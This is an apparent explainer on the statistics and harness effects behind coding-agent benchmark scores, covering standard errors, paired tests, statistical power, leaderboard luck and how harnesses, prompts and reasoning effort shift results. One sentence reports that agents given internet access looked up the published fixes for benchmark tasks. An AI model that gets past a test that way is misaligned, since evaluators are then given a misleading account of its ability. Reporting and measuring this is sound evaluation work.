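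*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, for customer-service agents, because every customer needs the agent to succeed. GPT-4o, then among the best models, succeeded on less than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail part was below 25%. Bjarnason and colleagues found a similar spread in coding agents. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview had a pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 (the chance of at least one success in five attempts) of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In another, Devstral-2 had a pass rate of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

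Pass@k describes what a developer could get from retrying, but only if there is a way to recognise the successful attempt. If an agent submits five patches and one works, someone still has to find out which one. Pass^k matters more when the agent works unattended.

### The luck of the task selection

Reruns can't show how a model would have done on other tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with this by treating the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. A score is then an estimate of the pass rate on the whole pool, and it has a standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. For one attempt at each of n tasks and a pass rate p, the standard error is

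SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

By this formula, Devstral-2's score of 63.5% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 points. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so a single run with this score is compatible with a true rate from about 59% to 68%.

The formula covers both sources of chance, and Devstral-2's ten runs make it possible to separate them. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points from run to run. Variances, the squares of these figures, add up, so the task selection contributes √(2.15² − 1.1²), or about 1.9 points. If the testers had run Devstral-2 a thousand times, those 1.9 points would still be there. With K attempts per task, the variance of the score is

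(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n

Only the second term has K under it, while n divides both.

For this reason, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) objects to error bars that come from reruns alone, and criticises the original Terminal-Bench paper for using them. They show only how much a score might change on the same tasks. That is enough only when no other tasks matter, and people read coding benchmarks as evidence about code the benchmarks don't contain. *EvoWeb* notes the same limit in its own figures, which don't include the uncertainty from the choice of its 32 applications.

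Even the full formula can give too small a standard error, because it assumes that the tasks are independent. A model that does well on one Django bug may be more likely to do well on the next. Miller found that allowing for such links between questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

### Two models on the same tasks

One could compare two models by combining their separate standard errors, as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). On 132 pass-or-fail tasks, scores of 45.5% and 42.8% would then differ by 2.7 points with a standard error of 6.1. But this throws information away. Both models attempted the same tasks, and an unusually hard selection would have lowered both scores. Miller recommends taking the difference on each task and calculating the standard error of those differences. This is a paired comparison. When tasks are simply passed or failed, it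 depends on only three numbers:

SE of the difference = √((d − g²) / n)

The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is √((d − g²) / n), where d is the share of tasks that one model passes and the other fails, g is the gap, and n is the number of tasks. In Liu and Han's runs, two different models disagreed on a median of 26% of tasks. At that rate, a gap of 2.7 points on 132 tasks has a standard error of √((0.26 − 0.027²) / 132), or about 4.4 points. The gap is 0.6 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −6 to +11 points, so a single run like this can't distinguish the leader from a slightly worse model.

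McNemar's test reaches the same verdict by counting. It ignores every task on which the models agree and asks whether the rest split more unevenly than a fair coin would. If A alone passes b tasks and B alone passes c, then, in the notation of counts, the statistic that *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The usual cut-off for statistical significance is 3.84, which the statistic exceeds about 5% of the time when two models are equally good. In the example, the models disagree on about 34 tasks, and a split of 19 to 15 gives A a lead of 3 points and a statistic of (19 − 15)²/34 = 0.47. A fair coin tossed 34 times would split at least that unevenly 61% of the time. Under an exact version of the test, which uses these coin-toss probabilities directly, a result needs a split of at least 24 to 10 for significance, a lead of 10.6 points.

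A gap of 28 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. It amounts to 37 tasks, so the models must disagree on at least that many. Suppose they disagree on 49, with one model solving 43 of them and the other solving the remaining 6. The standard error is then 4.7 points, about a sixth of the gap. A fair coin flipped 49 times would produce a split this uneven less than once in ten million tries.

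Cognition runs each model five times at each effort level and averages the results. Averaging reduces only the variation between attempts, which accounts for roughly half of the 26% disagreement, since two models with identical chances on every task would still disagree about as often as a rerun does, say on 13% of tasks. Five attempts lower the standard error from 4.4 points to 3.4, and no number of attempts would lower it below about 3.1. Opus 5.5's 2.7-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would therefore be less than one standard error however many attempts were averaged. These figures are rough because the disagreement rates come from another benchmark and FrontierCode gives partial credit, but they would have to be far off to change the conclusion.

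Most leaderboards don't publish which tasks each model passed, so readers can't do a paired test. But Wang found that, across many pairs of models with similar scores, the paired standard error of the difference was about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score, so readers can use the ordinary one as an estimate. For Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0, this estimate is 4.3 points, close to the 4.4 above. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, it is 5.9 points for one attempt per task. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 6.6 points, barely more than one standard error, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 by 23 points, nearly four standard errors.

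### How many tasks and attempts are enough

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equal, since the benchmark may be too small to reveal one. The chance of detecting a real gap of a given size is called statistical power, and testers usually aim for 80%. Miller gives the number of tasks this takes at the usual 5% cut-off:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

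Here δ is the gap to be detected, ω² is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the models, and σ_A² and σ_B² are each model's variance between attempts at the same task. Averaging over K_A and K_B attempts reduces the effect of the variance between attempts. In Miller's example, which assumes no such variance, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions. With the rates assumed above for FrontierCode, a benchmark of 132 tasks with five attempts at each can detect a gap of about ten points. Detecting a gap of 2.7 points would take about 1,700 tasks.

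Liu and Han did this calculation for their comparisons of harnesses, in which two runs of a model disagree on about 14% of tasks. With 445 tasks, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. With 45 tasks, they have only a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 12.9 points, and no difference, however large, would give them an 80% chance. This is because two runs disagree on only about six of the 45 tasks. A difference can pass the exact test only if the runs disagree on at least six tasks, and if they disagree on exactly six, all six must favour the same run.

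Small task sets can still distinguish models with very different pass rates, because their results differ on more tasks. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 12 more of the 45 tasks than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Even if their results differed on nearly half the tasks, with Opus passing 17 of those and DeepSeek passing 5, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time.

Running each model more times is the right way to reduce chance variation when the tasks are fixed and the models are closely related. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the median variation they found, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Their calculation includes only variation between runs, so it applies only to improvement on those 500 tasks. Wang found that for two versions of a model trained from the same starting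 point, task selection added only a sixth as much standard error as variation between attempts, so averaging repeated attempts is very effective in such a case.

A team that cares about only one task cannot average over others. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six pairings of harness and open-weight model 52 times. One pairing's results typically varied more between runs than the six averages differed from one another. A team comparing two pairings on three runs each would have ranked the weaker one higher 28 to 44% of the time. Even a well-established average difference can be a poor guide to the next run. Switching to a larger model brought an average gain more than seven standard errors from zero, but a single run of each still favoured the smaller model 28% of the time.

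Long tasks make it harder to include both many tasks and many attempts at each. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of 34 tasks, each run five times with up to 20 hours per run. Repeating the runs makes each task's result less noisy, but doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 34 tasks.

Adding tasks helps only up to a point when the aim is to rank models rather than finished products. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks, many of which tested each model in only a few harnesses. It scored the reliability of a ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the variation behind the ranking reflects real differences. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness scored at least 0.94, but rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised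 the scores for models alone by at most about 0.10, because adding tasks doesn't average out the effect of the harness.

### The top of a long leaderboard

The calculations so far assume that someone chose the two models before seeing the scores. Leaderboard readers usually look at whichever model came first, and that model is more likely to have been lucky than one picked at random. If ten models would each pass 80% of an endless supply of tasks, and each is tested on its own random sample of 500, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. On average, the highest score will be about 2.8 points too high, and the winner will lead the runner-up by about one point, even though all ten are equally good.

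Real models are tested on the same tasks, so they share some of their luck, and chance inflates the top score less than it would if their luck were independent. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation for 173 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of February 2026. They drew a random set of tasks from the benchmark 5,000 times, ranked the entries on each set, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for the sets being smaller than the full benchmark, they concluded that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. Treating tasks from the same project as a group barely changed the result. In 2025 the record on that leaderboard rose 13 times, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

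The order at the top was just as uncertain. The tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues identified a leading group of 13 entries that the benchmark couldn't reliably rank against one another. With a stricter standard of evidence, the group grew to 24.

Long leaderboards also involve many comparisons. Testing 20 pairs of equally good models at the 5% level will produce, on average, one significant difference by chance. After correcting for this in a public comparison of many models, *evalci* (2026), a software library for such tests, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

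Halving the inflation in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks. A safeguard that needs no extra tasks is to choose the winner on one half of the tasks and score it on the other. When Xu and colleagues did this on 14 benchmarks, most of them outside software engineering, the winner's two scores differed by 2.4 points on average. Their correction reduced the difference to 0.7 points.

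## How much does the harness change a model's score?

Researchers who keep the model fixed and swap the harness have reported differences in coding scores from zero to 27 points. The largest is about equal to the gap between the first- and eighth-place models on FrontierCode 2.0. But when Liu and Han compared harness swaps with plain reruns, a swap typically changed no more outcomes than a rerun did. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used different models, tasks and harnesses.

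### What a harness controls at each step

An agent works in a loop. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures, C, U and T. If s is the state of the job (the conversation so far, the files, the remaining budget), each step runs

c = C(s),  a = the model's response to c,  (o, s′) = U(s, a)

C selects the text c that the model receives. The model responds with an action a, such as a command. U carries out the action, collects the output o and updates the state to s′. T checks the state to determine whether to stop. The model supplies only a, so a model that could fix a bug may still fail because of C, U or T.

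The text c begins with a preamble, consisting of the system prompt and the tool definitions, which the harness sends again at every step. Liu and Han measured it at about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The preamble contains instructions for how to work and how to submit the result, and bad instructions can cause a correct fix to fail. For example, if the model has to type out its patch as text instead of editing the files, one wrong line number can make the evaluator's program reject the patch.

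The tools determine what the model can look up and change. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, so Liu and Han, who ran their agents without internet access, installed it in advance. Without it, the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed 6 of 45 hard tasks instead of 11, though a difference of that size could be chance.

The history grows with every step, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. mini-SWE-agent never shortens the history, so a long attempt ends when the history no longer fits. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 attempts in one run ended this way. Claude Code and OpenCode compress the older parts of the history, which avoids the overflow but can discard something the model needs later. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested compression on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a program from scratch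 that behaves like an existing one. Adding compression to mini-SWE-agent lowered the score by 4.9 points with Qwen3.7-Max and by 3.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Harnesses also cap the length of a single response. In Liu and Han's runs, OpenCode's cap was 32,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B hit this cap in 34 of 447 attempts on the easier tasks, which ended the attempt each time. All but one of the 34 attempts failed, and 32 made no changes to the code. The same model hit Claude Code's cap in 52 attempts, but Claude Code prompts the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the cap.

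Many of the remaining failures depend on how the harness handles errors and when it lets the agent stop. Vats and Golev sorted the failures of three harnesses and found similar patterns with both of their models. Goose often stopped when it was stuck, without submitting a wrong answer. OpenHands-SDK, which has built-in retries and verification steps, more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or used up its 40 turns. OpenCode had no turn limit and sometimes reached the 15-minute time limit instead. A developer would therefore have to check OpenHands-SDK's results more carefully and wait longer for OpenCode's.

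### The case for large effects

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. If both runs covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks, the 9.5-point gain is about five standard errors, far more than chance would produce. The gain is also nearly as large as Claude Fable 5's 10.8-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark in June.

Score differences are larger on public leaderboards. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Hu and colleagues found that one model's scores differed by 19.4 points between its best and worst harness, compared with 22.8 points between different Claude models in one harness. However, different teams submit these entries, and some tune their harness to the benchmark or allow more steps.

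Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, removed many of these differences. In the June 2026 version of their study, they gave every harness the same 350 bug reports from 43 projects in eight programming languages. The task prompt, the container, the one-hour time limit and the method of collecting the patch were also the same. Each harness kept its own system prompt, tools, memory and stopping rule. Five harnesses ran with two models:

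| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | GLM 5.1's lead, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.4% | 66.0% | 26 |
| Hermes Agent | 71.1% | 62.6% | 30 |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3% | 58.3% | 42 |
| GenericAgent | 63.1% | 38.6% | 86 |
| NanoBot | 60.9% | 47.4% | 47 |

Across the five harnesses, GLM 5.1's score varies by 12.5 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 27.4. Zheng and colleagues also ran nine models in OpenClaw alone, where scores ranged from 48.6% for Seed 2.0-mini to 78.0% for GPT-5.5, a spread of 29.4 points. The gap between Qwen 3.6-flash's best and worst harnesses was therefore almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of nine models. GLM 5.1 scores higher than Qwen 3.6-flash in every harness, but its lead is more than three times as large in GenericAgent as in OpenClaw. Qwen 3.6-flash in OpenClaw also beats GLM 5.1 in either of the two weakest harnesses, so a leaderboard that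 mixed harnesses could rank the weaker model first.

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread on a broader set of office and programming jobs. The May 2026 version has 106 tasks, 22 of them in software engineering, and runs eight models in each of six harnesses. Averaged over the models, the harnesses scored from 52.4 for OpenClaw to 76.2 for NanoBot, a difference of 23.8 points. The score is how much of the job an agent completed, multiplied by another language model's grade for how well the agent worked. On completion alone, the difference was 21.6 points. Many of the failures came late in the job. In 36% of the failed runs, the agent broke the required output format, for example by leaving rows out of a file. In 25%, a tool failed or the harness blocked a command, and the agent didn't recover.

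Hu and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a harness produce the gains. They started from mini-SWE-agent and added one component at a time, then all of them together, in a harness they call NanoHarness. Both models ran on all 200 ProgramBench tasks:

| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| NanoHarness | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
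| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

Dedicated tools for reading, writing and finding files added 4.6 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Letting the agent hand work to specialised helpers, such as one that compares the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5 points respectively. General-purpose helpers for stages like design or code generation lowered the scores.

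In one of their cases, an agent had to rebuild jq, a tool for processing data files. In mini-SWE-agent, it made 133 trial runs of the original program, focusing on fine details, and its version passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it made 43 trial runs and passed 68%. In another case, the agent had to rebuild the calendar program calcurse. In mini-SWE-agent, it made only three trial runs before writing its code and passed 62%. In NanoHarness, it made 45 and passed 75%. The fuller harness led the agent to explore less in the first case and more in the second, so the gain doesn't come simply from more effort.

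### Single runs and badly connected harnesses

Liu and Han object that almost all figures like these come from a single run of each configuration, and that reruns of one unchanged agent can differ by up to six points, as Bjarnason and colleagues found. This is a serious problem for small differences. In Vats and Golev's study, MiniMax M2.5 passed 38% of 50 tasks in Goose and 46% in OpenCode, a difference of four tasks. But chance would account for very little of the largest differences. With 350 tasks, the standard error of a score is about 2.7 points, so the 27.4-point spread for Qwen 3.6-flash is about ten standard errors wide.

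The other objection is that some harnesses may have been poorly connected to the test. OpenClaw is a general-purpose assistant that doesn't normally produce the patch file SWE-bench expects, so it needs an adapter. Zheng and colleagues tested OpenClaw with two adapters, using GLM 5.1 both times. The minimal adapter asked the model to type out a patch in its final answer. With it, OpenClaw resolved 19.1% of the tasks, and the evaluator couldn't apply 69% of the patches. The full adapter lets the model edit the files and then extracts the changes. With that one, OpenClaw resolved 73.4% of the tasks, and fewer than 1.5% of the patches failed to apply.

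That is a difference of 54 points with the same model in the same harness. It mostly reflects how the harness was connected to the test, so it isn't evidence that one harness makes a model better at programming. All five harnesses in the main comparison had full adapters, so the 27.4 points don't include this error. But each harness needs its own adapter, and some may fit better than others.

The two large comparisons also produced conflicting rankings. OpenClaw was the best of the five harnesses on Claw-SWE-Bench and the worst of the six on Harness-Bench. NanoBot was the best on Harness-Bench, but on Claw-SWE-Bench it came last with GLM 5.1 and second to last with Qwen 3.6-flash. The tasks, models and settings all differed, so it's hard to say why the rankings changed. Still, the reversal suggests that the spreads measure how well a harness suits a particular model and test, rather than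 how good the harness is in general.

### A harness swap compared with a rerun

Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses that developers use: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Six were open-weight or low-cost models from Chinese developers, and the seventh was Claude Opus 5.5. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted the easier ones, 445 of which could be scored. Every model had at least one rerun. The agents worked offline, because in earlier runs with internet access many had looked up the published fix.

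Their main measure is how many outcomes flip from one run to another. The medians on the 45 hard tasks were:

| What changed between the two runs | Share of outcomes that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

When the same model is run twice, about six of the 45 outcomes flip, whether or not the harness changes. If the harness had a strong effect of its own, changing it should flip more than six, as changing the model does. Flips also go in both directions and mostly cancel out, so total scores move much less than the 13 points that six flips in one direction would produce.

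Two other checks gave similar results. For five of the models, Liu and Han measured how closely the source files edited in two attempts at the same task matched, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same files. The score was 0.80 when they reran the same model in the same harness, 0.79 when they changed the harness, and 0.74 when they changed the model. They also looked for tasks that one harness reliably wins. In 12 cases, one harness solved a task and the other failed it in both of two rounds. The same harness won both rounds in five of these cases and the winner switched in seven, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared two models this way, the same model won both rounds on 10 of 15 tasks, which is more than half but could also be chance.

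On the easier tasks, the pass rates were as follows, with reruns after a comma:

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

Comparing the three harnesses in pairs on each of the four models gives twelve comparisons. In eight of them, the data rule out a difference of more than five points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code, a large commercial product, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal research harness, score 0.2 points apart. The DeepSeek row shows how a single round can mislead. In the first round, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which would have been statistically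 significant on its own. Over both rounds, the lead is 1.8 points and isn't significant.

The clearest exception in the table is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. OpenCode's response cap probably explains part of the gap, though perhaps not all of it, since 33 of the model's failures there ended when it hit the cap. Liu and Han tested this on 73 tasks where the cap had ended at least one attempt. Raising the cap from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens increased the passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which suggests an effect but is not statistically significant. They also gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to make a model continue. On 41 affected tasks, the average pass rate rose from 59% to 63%, which could also be due to chance.

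With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks over two runs. This is the largest gap in the 21 comparisons on those tasks, so luck has probably inflated it, and on the easier tasks the two harnesses are less than two points apart. But Liu and Han also found that the differences between OpenCode and the other two harnesses vary from model to model by more than chance would allow. OpenCode suits some models better than others, so someone who tested it only with Qwen3.8-27B, where it did poorly, or only with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could misjudge how well it works with other models.

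The experiment can't rule out an effect of a few points for a single model. All three harnesses are also mature products that work well with SWE-bench tasks, and a badly designed harness could do worse. Most of the evidence concerns bug fixes. Liu and Han also tried 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the harnesses passed 19, 20 and 20 of them, but that was one run with one small model.

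### What the harness does to the cost

Costs differed more between harnesses than pass rates did. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. The model passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that chance could easily explain. With Claude Opus 5.5, costs barely differed, at $0.42 per attempt in Claude Code and $0.39 in each of the other harnesses.

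The number of tokens used depends on the length of the preamble, how much of the history the harness keeps, and how many steps the model takes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had the shortest preamble but used the most tokens, because it took 141 steps per task to Claude Code's 104 and each step sends the whole history again.

Vats and Golev's fortyfold difference in tokens between Goose and OpenCode is much larger than any cost difference Liu and Han found. This may be partly because Vats and Golev count all tokens equally, while Liu and Han price them. Vendors charge much less for input the model has recently processed, which makes up most of an agent's input. Vats and Golev also note that the harnesses may count tokens differently. They found that OpenCode averaged about two turns per task in which it neither changed a file nor ran a new command, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose.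 The user pays and waits for these turns.

Using more tokens doesn't reliably raise a model's score. Vats and Golev cite two Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for Claude Opus 4.5, 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. The harness with the lower score used 65 times as many input tokens.

### Harnesses compared with models

Liu and Han also cite Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 benchmark that ranks whole agent systems. Its scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Part of this gap arises because twelve entries are more likely than five to include an unusually high or low score. If models and harnesses varied equally, the twelve models would span about 1.4 times as much as the five harnesses. The actual ratio is 3.4, so the models did differ more. The same correction strengthens Claw-SWE-Bench's result, where five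 harnesses spanned nearly as much as nine models, at least for Qwen 3.6-flash. Most runs in Agents' Last Exam were also single runs, so some of its 4.9 points may be chance.

The evidence is mixed on whether models do better in their own company's harness. If harnesses mattered a great deal, they should have a clear advantage there, since the company can design the two together. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, compared Claude Code and Codex with the simpler harnesses it normally uses, and neither product did clearly better. On Harness-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower in OpenAI's Codex than in NanoBot. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek's own harness passed 21 of Liu and Han's hard tasks, while the three general harnesses passed between 19 and 23. However, Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro in Claude Code.

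### Frontier models and weaker ones

Several studies found that stronger models depend less on the harness. On Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses. Hu and colleagues saw the same trend on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where using OpenHands instead of mini-SWE-agent added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own runs on 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max, and it was 0.6 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The advantage didn't shrink steadily across the DeepSeek models, since OpenCode also did little for the oldest one and helped the ones in between most.

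Claude Opus 5.5 fits this pattern. On the 45 hard tasks, its runs in the three harnesses differed by at most two passes. On 373 of the 391 easier tasks, the outcome was the same in all three. A model that passes 95% of the tasks has little room to improve, so the easier tasks alone would be weak evidence, but the hard tasks left more room and the results still barely differed. Claude Opus 5 was also steady when Liu and Han changed Claude Code itself. They removed its file-editing tools, then its command line, and then tried a year-old version. The model passed between 34 and 37 of the 45 hard tasks each time.

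All of these coding results come from repairing reported bugs, and the trend can reverse on other tasks. On ProgramBench, OpenCode did not consistently help older models, but it raised the scores of the strongest model in each family, Qwen3.7-Max by 8.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 7.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine that models may have been trained on, while writing a whole program leaves more for a good harness to organise, if the model is capable enough to use the harness.

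*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office workflows in several languages, is a stronger counterexample. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of its tasks in Claude Code but only 69.8% in Codex. The scores of GLM-5.1, a less capable model, stayed within one point of each other across all four harnesses. Codex is OpenAI's harness, and Claude Opus 4.7 also did worst in it, so the gap may come from running Claude models in a competitor's product. That would still affect a leaderboard that ran every model in Codex.

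The table lists the main results by how strong the model was when the researchers tested it:

| Model | Standing when tested | Tasks | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Frontier | Bug repair, 391 easier tasks | 93.1% to 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Frontier | Office workflows | 69.8% to 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Frontier | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | Frontier | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.9% to 49.6% |
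| GLM 5.1 | Weaker | Bug repair, Claw-SWE-Bench | 60.9% to 73.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | Weaker | Office workflows | 78.1% to 79.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Weaker | Bug repair, 445 easier tasks | 70.1% to 79.3% |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | Weaker | Bug repair, Claw-SWE-Bench | 38.6% to 66.0% |

GLM 5.1's score varies across harnesses by 12.5 points on one benchmark and 0.9 on the other. A model's sensitivity to the harness can therefore vary between benchmarks, and "stronger models need the harness less" holds only as a rough rule for bug repair.

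The evidence is thin for the newest models. Liu and Han tested no model from OpenAI or Google, so their results can't show how GPT-6 Astra would do outside Codex. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 6.6 points, with each model in its maker's harness. In Liu and Han's data, Claude Code could add up to four points to Opus 5.5's score on the easier bug repairs. If something similar holds for Terminal-Bench, the harness could account for more than half of that lead. The harness is less likely to explain Opus 5.5's lead over cheaper models. Opus 5.5 beat DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by roughly 10 to 12 points on the easier tasks in each of the three harnesses, and by more than 20 on the hard ones.

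## How do prompts, reasoning effort and safeguards change the ranking?

After fixing the model and the harness, a tester still has to write the instructions, choose a reasoning-effort level and decide how to score an attempt that a safety filter stops. Instructions seldom change the order of the models, but effort can change it a great deal. Claude Fable 5's score on the hardest FrontierCode tasks, for example, nearly tripled between its lowest and highest effort settings. Safeguards can lower a model's score on tasks it has the skill to do.

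### Rewording the task

SWE-bench gives agents bug reports, which *RealSWE* (2026) describes as different from the requests that users type to a coding agent. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) altered tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro without changing their meaning, and ran four models on them in two harnesses. Resolve rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and rose by less than a point in the other three. But the order of the models stayed the same in three of the four combinations of harness and benchmark, and in the fourth, two models that had been 0.2 points apart swapped places.

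Rankings changed more when a user edited the code the agent was working on. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), which ran nine models three times each, the top two models kept their places, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 85.2% to 83.3%. MiniMax M2.7 fell from 76.5% to 62.7%, which moved it from third place to eighth. GLM 5.1 lost 4.3 points but rose from seventh to fourth. The models in third to eighth place had started within 6.2 points of one another, so small differences in how much each one lost could change their order.

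### Instruction files and borrowed prompts

Many projects now contain a file of instructions for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which might describe the codebase's layout, the test commands and the house style. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of model and harness with and without such files, on 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks and 138 tasks from less popular projects. Files generated by the agents lowered the pass rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points. Chance could explain all three changes. But the generated files raised costs by 20% and 23%, because agents following the instructions ran more tests and read more files.

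Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three ways of giving two agents this information, with three runs per task:

| Instructions | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | Codex with GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Files to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Codex is ahead in the first row and behind in the last, but this is probably not a real reversal. The agents didn't attempt exactly the same tasks, and the study has too few tasks to detect effects of this size.

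Khatri also looked at attempts that narrowly failed, to see whether an instruction file could have prevented the failures. One task required renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure, a poor design choice that a description of the codebase wouldn't have prevented. The files had a more visible effect on how one agent worked. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about ten minutes sooner, though this comes from only five tasks.

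Gloaguen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from matching the prompt to the agent when they exchanged the prompts that Codex and Claude Code use to generate instruction files. Claude Code did better with files made from the Codex prompt. The two GPT models also did better with the Codex prompt on SWE-bench Lite, but worse with it on the other tasks.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to delete instructions such as "include a final verification step", which they may have written for older models. Opus 5 checks its work without being told to, and the extra instruction makes it check too much, which uses more tokens without improving quality. A small practitioner trial supports this. Insight Tech APAC (2026) ran Opus 5 five times, three of them without its usual self-review step, and every run produced a change that merged on the first cycle. The step added up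 to $25 in cost. Five runs are too few to reveal a modest difference in quality. Insight Tech APAC also found that Fable 5 behaves differently with the same step, so a tester who puts one "check your work" instruction in every model's prompt may be improving one model's results while only increasing another's cost.

### Why one model has several rows

According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, reasoning effort affects how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes before checking in with the user, as well as how long it thinks. At low effort, Claude tends to ask for missing context instead of using tokens to work it out. That may suit a developer who is at the keyboard, but in most benchmarks nobody is available to answer its questions.

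Each setting produces an agent with its own score, speed and price, so Artificial Analysis lists effort levels as separate rows, and most models appear several times on CursorBench, a benchmark made from real sessions in the code editor Cursor. Epoch AI's copy of the CursorBench leaderboard includes the cost, token use and number of steps for every level.

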